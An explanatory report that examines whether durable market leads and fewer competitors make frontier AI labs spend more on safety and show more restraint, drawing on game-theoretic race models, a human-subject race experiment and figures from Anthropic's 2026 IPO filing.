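# How durable market leads affect safety spending and restraint at frontier AI labs

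## What is a moat, and how could it affect safety?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level available at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies sell access to their models and spend most of what they earn, sometimes more, on computing power and research for the next model. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a lab puts into reducing the harm a model could do, such as helping a criminal break into a computer network. A lab can also show restraint, which means giving up speed or sales for the sake of safety by testing for longer, limiting access, delaying a release or pausing training.

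Safety investment and restraint both require a lab to give something up, and how much depends on how close its competitors are. Some people argue that a lab with a secure position and healthy profits has room to be careful, while a lab that sells much the same product as everyone else does not. Others reply that labs hurry because they want a secure position.

### Moats, leads and margins

According to *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025), the investor Warren Buffett popularized the word "moat" for the lasting advantages that protect a company's profits and market share. An AI lab's moat is anything that keeps rivals from competing away its lead or profits. A moat is durable if it is expected to last for years.

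A lab's lead is its distance in capability from its nearest rival, usually stated in months. If a lab releases a model in April and a rival matches it in August, the lead was four months. A lab's margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Its operating margin also deducts research and other running costs, so it can be much lower. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimated from the company's prospectus that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the company made an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months.

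Models become commoditized when they are interchangeable, so customers choose on price and margins fall. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whose talk Nolan reported in May 2025, thought this was already happening. He saw no network effects or barriers to entry protecting the leading labs, apart from access to enormous amounts of capital. His evidence was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built a competitive model for around $1.6 billion, partly by drawing on open-source work. He argued that anyone with that much money could do the same.

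In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj accept this argument's premise that patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep competitors out for long, but they reject its conclusion. To profit from an invention, a firm also needs what economists call complementary assets, and they expect the firms that control these assets to dominate a concentrated market. They list six for AI: computing power, the capacity to serve models to customers, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback that improves a model. If a newcomer must build a testing operation before large customers or regulators will trust it, safety investment protects the incumbent's business as well as the public.

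A lab's advantage could come from capability, computing power, customers or distribution, and these vary in strength. Anthropic's customers look less captive than its growth might suggest. Fried (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that many pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment. But The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, which suggests that few were eager to leave. Anthropic also relies partly on other companies for distribution. Fried attributed nearly half of its first-half revenue to cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it.

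### Where the computing power goes, and what restraint costs

A lab uses the same chips to answer customers' requests, train and study more capable models, and do safety research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated that at most 27 percent of it paid for serving customers and at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use, with free access making up the rest. The estimate counts safety research in the 66 percent but doesn't list it separately. Anthropic says all its work shares a single pool of computing power, and it does not disclose how it decides the split.

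A lab's losses from restraint differ by use. When it delays a release or limits customers' access, it loses the extra sales the new model would have brought. This loss is smaller than the new model's total revenue because customers keep paying for the old one. Anthropic has also had more demand than its chips could serve, so it would still have used the capacity it held back from a new model. However, customers who pay by usage may move to a rival with a better model.

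A lab that pauses capability research mainly loses time. Its rivals keep training, and its lead shrinks by roughly the length of the pause. It also has to keep paying its bills. Anthropic's computing contracts, for example, run for years and, as Fried reported, include minimum payments regardless of how much capacity the company uses.

When a lab uses chips for safety research, such as probing a model for dangerous behaviour, it gives up the chance to sell that computing time or use it for training. It gives up less if it has already paused a training run, because the freed chips have fewer competing uses. A pause can therefore let a lab do more safety research at less sacrifice to its other work, provided that it has enough safety researchers to use the computing time.

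### Two opposed claims

The case for moats begins with the slack they give a lab. A lab with wide margins can pay for safety teams that bring in no revenue and can absorb some months of lost sales. A lab with a long lead can stop to test a model without losing its place. It also has more to lose from a disaster, because a scandal or a revoked licence would destroy years of expected profit. Commoditization removes this slack. When customers see no difference between models and margins are thin, managers come under pressure to cut expenses that customers do not notice, including a good deal of safety work.

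The opposing argument is that the prospect of a moat increases the prize, the gain that goes to the winner of a race and not to the other developers. Suppose the first lab to reach some level of capability will keep its customers for a decade. Each month before that point then matters a great deal, investors will pay for speed, and two months of extra testing could lose the lab a decade of business. If models are bound to become interchangeable, labs gain much less by arriving first and have less reason to rush. On this view, the slack that a moat provides comes too late, after the dangerous part of the race.

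Much of the disagreement about moats goes away once one separates whether a lab can afford restraint from whether restraint serves its interests. Profits make restraint more affordable, but their effect on the lab's incentives depends on whether it already has a moat. A lab that has one may have slack, while a lab still trying to win one has a reason to hurry. People who think moats make labs careful usually have the first case in mind, and people who think moats make labs reckless usually have the second.

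People disagree about whether a lab ever comes to feel that its moat is secure. Because the field moves so fast, today's leader may regard its position as worthless unless it also wins the next round. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand but will not slow development alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. On this reading, Anthropic has the capacity for restraint but not the incentive. Profit need not be the only incentive, however. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) notes that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects.

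### A hypothetical example in months and dollars

The figures in this example are invented but similar in scale to Anthropic's in the second quarter of 2026, when the Hindustan Times put its revenue at $11.6 billion.

A lab has finished a new model and could release it today. Its existing models bring in $3 billion a month after serving costs. The new model would add $400 million a month until a rival matches it, and $100 million a month after that. The nearest rival will release an equal model on a fixed date, whatever the lab does. The lab's safety staff ask for two more months of testing, and the managers agree.

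Suppose first that the lab is four months ahead. The two-month delay cuts the time it sells the best model alone from four months to two. At $400 million a month, the lab gives up $0.8 billion, but it still releases two months before its rival, so customers never have a reason to leave.

Now suppose the lab is only one month ahead. Without the delay, it would have earned $400 million from a month alone on the market and $100 million from a month alongside its rival. It gives up that $500 million, which is less than before because it would have had less time alone. But the rival now has the best model to itself for a month. If a tenth of the lab's customers move, the lab loses $300 million a month until they return. That comes to $300 million if they return as soon as the lab releases its model, and $3 billion if they stay away for ten months.

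| | Four months ahead | One month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a two-month delay | Two months ahead | One month behind |
| Extra profit from the new model given up | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Profit from existing customers lost | None | $0.3 billion to $3 billion |
| Total cost | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion to $3.5 billion |

The short lead makes restraint more expensive only if customers are slow to come back. When models are fully interchangeable and customers switch freely, the same delay costs $0.8 billion in both cases. Habit, contracts and the work of moving software from one model to another raise the cost with the short lead to $3.5 billion. These things also protect a lab once it is in front, so strong customer loyalty helps a leader that waits but makes waiting more expensive for a lab in a close race.

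A lab with Anthropic's cash reserves could afford either loss. Anthropic's operating profit in that quarter was close to $1 billion, so a lab in its position would give up most of one quarter's profit in the cheapest case and more than three full quarters of profit in the most expensive. In this example, the shorter lead changes the lab's incentive far more than its ability to absorb the loss.

The most doubtful assumption is that the rival's date is fixed. Some rivals are fast followers, developers that reach the leader's level months later and at lower cost. One of their methods is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. A follower cannot distil a model that nobody outside the lab can use, so delaying the release would also delay the follower, and the lab's lead would shrink by less than two months. A rival could also respond by speeding up or cutting its own tests,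 and formal race models include these responses.

### How durable are leads now?

In recent measurements, most leads are weeks or months long. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, so open-weight models have not been catching up, at least on this index.

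How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that faulty hosting of the open models may explain some of the difference. If that ratio still holds, a four-month lag on public benchmarks is closer to eight months. A short lag can also accompany a wide gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the strongest closed model scored 60.

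The open-weight lag shows how long only closed labs have a capability, not the size of one lab's lead over its nearest closed rival. Turnover at the top of Epoch's index gives a rough idea of that lead. GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes in first place since February 2024 and a median stay of about seven weeks. The two-month delay in the example is longer than that median.

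These counts somewhat exaggerate the churn, because they include times when a lab replaced its own best model with a better one. Globaia, using the same index over a slightly different period, counts 12 changes between labs, which is still a lot in about three and a half years.

Prices have fallen quickly too. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Its data end in early 2025, and it doubted that the fastest declines would persist. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a smaller factor of five to ten a year. Epoch AI has interpreted the falling prices as a sign of more competition and large efficiency gains.

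Only the competitive part of that would count as commoditization. If the cost of serving a model falls as fast as its price, the lab keeps its margin. This seems to have happened at Anthropic, which lowered prices in September 2026 and said it had preserved its margins. The share of revenue it kept after serving costs had already risen from 12 percent in the first half of 2025 to 85 percent a year later. Tom's Hardware suspects that a chip shortage inflated the later figure by limiting how many customers the company could serve. Cheaper substitutes are also improving. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two recent open models could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

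No agreed threshold separates a durable moat from a passing one, but the definition implies some tests. Open-weight models would have to remain more than a year behind the frontier, and one lab would have to stay first through several generations of models. That lab would also have to maintain its margins after rivals began selling equally capable models for less, and keep its customers even when a rival's models were better. In the capability data, only GPT-4's year in the lead comes close, and that lead ended. The margins give more support for a durable moat, but one good year at one company during a chip shortage is weak evidence.

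Computing power and the capital to buy it are better candidates for a moat, since the contracts run for years and few firms can sign them. On this point, the views of Evans and of Azoulay and colleagues differ less than they first appear to. But a handful of companies share this moat. It may keep newcomers out and margins up for all of them, which would add to their capacity for restraint, while leaving each only weeks ahead of the next.

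## Does a bigger lead make the leader more careful?

A leader that slows down to test its model gives its followers a chance to overtake it by testing less, so it has to judge how cautious it can be without losing its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in which a longer lead makes the leader safer. Later work changes some of this model's assumptions and gets different answers.

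### How much safety a lead pays for

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's project succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

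A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can reflect commercial stakes as well as dislike, because a team minds losing more when the winner keeps a larger prize. For example, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a pledge to give away enormous profits as a reduction in enmity.

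Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader choose a safety level s. The follower can overtake only by making up the capability gap with dropped precautions, which means choosing a safety level just below s − gap. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − gap. If it leaves the leader alone, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

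(1 − e) × s ≥ s − gap, which simplifies to s ≤ gap ÷ e.

If the leader wins, its payoff equals its safety level, s, so it picks the highest level that does not tempt the follower to undercut it. That level is the gap divided by the enmity, or full safety if that ratio exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule with a shorter justification.

If full precautions would slow a team by ten months compared with taking none, a one-month lead is a gap of 0.1 and a four-month lead is a gap of 0.4.

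| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One month ahead | Safety 0.2, disaster risk 80% | Safety 0.1, disaster risk 90% |
| Four months ahead | Safety 0.8, disaster risk 20% | Safety 0.4, disaster risk 60% |

In the case with a four-month lead and enmity of 0.5, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.4 to win, for a payoff of 0.4. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.8, which is also 0.4, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The leader could maintain full safety with a five-month lead at this level of enmity, or a ten-month lead if enmity were 1.

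The percentages are artificial because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. A lead lets the leader be more careful because the follower would have to take too much risk to overtake. The leader needs a longer lead when losing is worse.

### What the teams know about each other

The rule above requires both teams to know the size of the gap. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each sets its safety level at its capability divided by 1 + e, up to full safety. A team with a capability of 1.2 and an enmity (e) of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.6, whether its rival's capability is 1.1 or 0.2. If it could see the rival's capability, it would choose 0.1 in the first case and full safety in the second. So a leader that cannot see its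 lead is not more careful when its rival is far behind, or less careful when the rival is close.

In a third case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper suggests this resembles AI research at the time, when people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. In this case, every team picks the same safety level. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes any win more dangerous, and the teams settle where these effects balance.

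The average risk of disaster in the three cases depends on how much capability matters. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a ceiling. If the ceiling is low, the teams differ little in capability, and cutting corners decides the race. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| What each team knows | Ceiling 0.5, enmity 0.5 | Ceiling 2, enmity 0.5 | Ceiling 2, enmity 1 |
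|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 19% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 23% | 42% |

Ignorance of capabilities is safest throughout. Public knowledge is sometimes worse than private knowledge, including in both columns where skill matters a lot. This is because only weak teams cut corners when capabilities are private, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams cut corners if their capabilities are close.

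Frontier labs more closely resemble the public case, at least for released models, because rankings such as Epoch AI's index show how far apart the labs are. Those rankings suggest leads of weeks or months, and for such leads this model predicts little safety unless enmity is also low.

### The leader that runs ahead and then waits

In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once, and the race ends when one of them wins. Labs, however, keep selling models and can speed up or slow down at any time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this kind of continuing race. It was published in September 2026, the month in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow capability development so that safety research could catch up.

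Their model has two firms, each of which chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, which is slower than racing, and sets a threshold that rises over time. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because existing AI models stay above the threshold until safety knowledge catches up.

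A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gets extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), since the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. A firm that slows down alone, against a rival that never slows, gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the results depend on how the effective hazard compares with these two cutoffs. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risks.

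In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard can fall into three ranges:

- Below 0.5, racing pays each firm more than pacing would, even if both paced. No stable outcome has the two firms keeping pace with safety forever. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, they race even when they can reward and punish each other for past behaviour.
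- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but a firm cannot bring that about just by slowing down, because its rival may carry on racing.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and universal racing is not. A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the pacing outcome, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader may race to some distance above the safety threshold and then stop while the follower closes the gap and safety advances. Once the firms are level, both pause until safety reaches them, then advance only as fast as safety does. The leader races ahead before stopping in examples where danger rises gradually with distance above the threshold. If danger jumps to a fixed level at the threshold, a leader that intends to wait does best to start waiting immediately.

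A leader that waits loses its entire lead, so it has reason to wait only if it expects its rival to stop racing after catching up. In the example with the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, Fudenberg and Koh set the effective hazard at 0.9 and put the leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. The leader's future profits are worth 0.345 for each unit of its initial rate of profit if it races from the start, and 0.340 if it slows down and the follower keeps racing after catching up. Their formulas give 0.370 if the leader slows down and the follower then does the same. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do once the lead is gone.

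Faster safety progress favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to restrain the firms. The model cannot test the argument that moats pay for safety, because it takes the speed of safety progress as given. A rich leader cannot hire safety researchers to move the threshold forward. If it could, high margins might encourage restraint.

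### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Labs train and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival and starts to affect profits and danger.

In the middle range of danger, the firms keep pacing because each will race if it sees the other stop. If each sees the other's speed only after a lag, a firm can race undetected during the lag and build a lead equal to the lag times 1 − g. Its rival cannot then close the gap because both are moving at full speed.

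With the same numbers, a lag before the rival notices a breakaway can end pacing. Suppose the danger is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. Pacing is then worth 0.400 to each firm. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, but its value rises with the lag and reaches 0.400 at about 0.61 units of the model's time. If the lag is longer, pacing collapses. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with no lag, while above the upper cutoff it survives any lag.

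Delaying a model's release for longer tests also keeps it hidden from rivals for longer. A lab could avoid this by letting outsiders report on its internal models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators inside the labs, such as staff from METR, an organization that tests AI systems.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing about rivals mostly adds to the danger. The results differ because they model a race in which each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close can only push a team to cut corners. When firms watch each other over time, a firm that sees its rival slow down can safely do the same. Labs release models several times a year and adjust their plans in between, which is closer to the second case, but a lab that expected one release to decide the race would be in the first.

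Fudenberg and Koh describe two related papers. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examine how incomplete information about unequal rivals affects safety investment, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race in which developers can learn more by waiting. A lead gives a lab time to wait and learn, but if it learns nothing useful, waiting only narrows its lead.

### How far away the finish is

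A lab's behaviour may also depend on how soon it expects the race to end. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which developers earn a modest benefit each round and the first to finish collects a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers avoid that cost and move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

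In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit is 4 a round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round and outweighs everything else. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 a round, and the developers care mainly about their current income. Unsafe strategies take over in the short race unless the risk of a setback is very high. Safe strategies do better in the long race, except where both the risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught are low.

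Suppose that, in a short race, unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones. Two unsafe developers then split the prize in two-thirds of the time, so they do better than two safe developers only if the risk of a setback is below about 33 percent. But an unsafe developer wins the whole prize whenever it meets a safe one, so imitation favours unsafe development until the risk reaches about 78 percent. Between those two levels of risk, developers end up unsafe even though they would all be better off safe. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found less unsafe development in both short and long races when a few developers had many more connections than the rest.

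No lab starts ahead in these models, so they don't directly show how the size of a lead matters. They do suggest that a leader would care about its current margins if it expected years of ordinary competition, because it would have income to protect, but would care more about winning if it expected a decisive breakthrough soon. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as describing a lab that believes it is in a short race.

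### What people did when they fell behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar race with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the online research platform Prolific and analysed data from 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

Players competed in pairs, each representing a company in a technology race. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The winner received a bonus worth £2, but a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For someone who always played Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent,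 depending on the group.

The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

The findings about competition come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. The clearest finding is that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled when their rival had just chosen it.

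The evidence on being ahead or behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, each step of lead instead raised the estimated odds by about a fifth. In a simpler analysis that ignored these differences, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

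Playing Unsafe moved a player forward, so the people in front included many who liked playing Unsafe. The researchers did not assign leads at random, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect. The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to take risks, because only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. In the 90 percent group, a player could even benefit from staying half a step behind an Unsafe rival and letting the rival carry the risk. Outside the game, a lab in second place can still do harm by releasing a dangerous model.

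The experiment gives fair evidence that rivals copy each other's recklessness, but little evidence that leaders become more careful. It kept the prize and the number of competitors the same for everyone, so it did not test the effect of a durable market lead.

### When a longer lead does not buy care

The prize for winning may grow along with the lead, which can cancel the lead's effect on safety. Stronger customer loyalty could have this effect, since it protects the leader but also makes second place worse. In Armstrong's model, doubling both the lead and the enmity (how bad a team thinks it is for a rival to win) leaves the leader's safety level unchanged. A two-month lead with an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.4, and so does a four-month lead with an enmity of 1.

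A leader may also make more profit by keeping its lead than by using it for safety. In Armstrong's model, teams care only about winning safely, so a leader that is sure to win has no other use for its extra months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns more at every moment that it is ahead. Their formulas can be applied to a leader on the safety threshold when the effective hazard is 0.9. With a lead of 0.1, slowing down is worth 0.370 and racing is worth 0.345. With a lead of 0.5, slowing down is worth only 0.337, so the leader does not slow down at once. The two options are worth the same at a lead of about 0.29. A longer lead takes longer to give up, so the leader loses more profit along the way and waits longer for the reward of a rival that also paces. In this middle range of danger, a leader with a bigger lead is therefore less careful.

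Capability may already be too far ahead of safety for the leader to pause. A leader slightly above Fudenberg and Koh's threshold may pause, since safety will soon catch up. A leader far above it would face a long wait, with danger and lost growth throughout, so beyond some distance it prefers to keep racing and hold on to its lead. The model therefore predicts restraint while the danger is still modest but not once it is greater.

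Finally, the harm may fall on other people. In both models the leader loses everything in a disaster, so it has a strong selfish reason to be careful. A lab that expected an accident to hurt the public but leave most of its profits intact would treat the risk as much smaller. By Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, firms race at any lead if the risk is small enough. They also note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took society's losses into account.

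## Do fewer rivals and bigger prizes slow the race or speed it up?

Besides lengthening the leader's lead, a durable moat can drive some labs out of the race and make first place worth more. In most race models from 2025 and 2026, a bigger or more decisive prize makes labs hurry. The models differ on whether fewer rivals make labs more careful, and the answer depends on who suffers when something goes wrong.

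### One pool of resources, split among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down.

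When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

A simple contest in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed shows why firms might respond this way. If one of two equal firms raises its speed by 1 percent, its chance of winning goes from 50 to about 50.25 percent, a proportional gain of 0.5 percent. If one of four equal firms does the same, its chance goes from 25 to about 25.19 percent, a proportional gain of 0.75 percent. Safety work that makes a win 1 percent more valuable is worth the same 1 percent however many rivals there are, so having more rivals raises a firm's gain from speed relative to its gain from safety.

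The model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, AGI is so dangerous that its expected value is negative, but the firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

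Suppose the prize is worth 10, every firm loses 40 in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40, or −5. A firm that stays out while a rival wins expects −0.3 × 40, or −12. Each firm would therefore rather win than let a rival win, although all of them would be better off if nobody built the technology.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about timing. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every firm's payoff, so it cancels out of the comparison that decides when to deploy, and a worse catastrophe does not deter firms from deploying. This result assumes that a firm cannot reduce the danger by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down does reduce the danger, so firms pause when the danger is great enough.

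Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and it raises the risk of catastrophe when the market has more firms than the critical size. With fewer firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms can fund safety as well as speed. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is close to the argument that moats fund safety, but it adds the condition that only a few labs share the money. Nobody has measured the prize or the danger well enough to say whether the real industry is above or below the critical size.

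### What one more month costs a racing lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world for a racing lab to accept it. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, chooses a share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes later models less dangerous. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, though it also spends longer at each level. At the end, one lab wins a commercial prize, and every lab keeps a base value. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the prize and every lab's base value.

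Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total that converts into a probability. A total of 1.39, for example, means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is how much cumulative hazard falls if all the labs take one month longer.

Now let one lab out of N consider delaying by a month alone.

1. **Benefit.** The lab's own work causes only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes V ÷ N.
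2. **Cost of waiting.** The lab receives its payoff a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
3. **Cost in the contest.** The delay lowers its chance of winning by κ × (N − 1) ÷ N², where κ measures how much a month's head start matters. Multiplying by the prize and dividing by what the lab expects to be worth gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π ÷ N. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end.

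The lab accepts the month if the benefit covers both costs. Multiplying everything by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle. A rule that delayed all the labs together would have a hurdle of only r, because the labs would count the whole reduction in hazard and nobody would lose ground in the contest. The difference between the hurdles has two sources:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | With three labs, percent a month |
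|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Unshared hazard | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |
| Racing lab's total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3 |

The unshared hazard arises because a lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times the reduction in danger to make up for waiting. The contest is by far the largest part. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

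### Two, three or four labs

In Gan's main calculations, the prize is worth three times a lab's base value. A lab with a higher hurdle puts more of its computing power into capability research, finishes sooner and takes more risk. The hurdles below for the less and more decisive contests come from applying the formula above.

| Case | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
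|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, contest twice as decisive | 15.8 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

An extra lab raises the hurdle because each lab then counts a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival to win the prize from. Four labs reach the model's ceiling of 95 percent, with the other 5 percent reserved for safety.

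These figures are based on Gan's assumption that adding a lab doesn't add danger if the pace stays the same, so three labs carry a third of the hazard each and four carry a quarter each. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect of competition on behaviour. In an alternative version, each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, as it might if every project were a separate chance for something to go wrong. The hurdle for three labs is still 8.3 percent, but Gan's formula gives 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five.

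In the alternative version, a fourth or fifth lab makes each lab slightly less eager to race. Total risk still rises in all of Gan's examples as the number of labs grows from one to five, because more labs are doing dangerous work. Going from three labs to two therefore helps mainly by ending one project, and barely changes how the other two labs behave. That benefit would shrink if the remaining labs took over the departing lab's chips. Gan gives each lab its own computing power and doesn't model such a transfer, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues start from a fixed pool, which is closer to a merger.

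### A model in which two rivals are the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year before Polborn co-wrote the paper on AGI and market structure, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and help the player win, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the least careful player. A more careful player would lose ground without making anyone safer, so all the players end up equally careless. The player that most wants to win determines how careless they are.

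The table uses the formula from Polborn's example, in which the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. In a mildly decisive contest, a player twice as strong as its rival is eight times as likely to win. In a very decisive one, a player 10 percent stronger is about 17 times as likely to win.

| Players | Chance of catastrophe, mildly decisive contest | Chance of catastrophe, very decisive contest |
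|---|---|---|
| Two | 6.7% | 42% |
| Three | 6.1% | 39% |
| Four | 5.2% | 35% |
| Ten | 2.6% | 21% |

Adding rivals makes recklessness less worthwhile in Polborn's model because it reduces the gain from recklessness much more than the harm from a catastrophe. A small step forward improves a player's chance of winning by an amount that depends on (N − 1) ÷ N², where N is the number of players. This term, which also appears in Gan's derivation, falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.22 with three and 0.19 with four. The harm from a catastrophe falls much less, because dying is just as bad for a player however many others die too.

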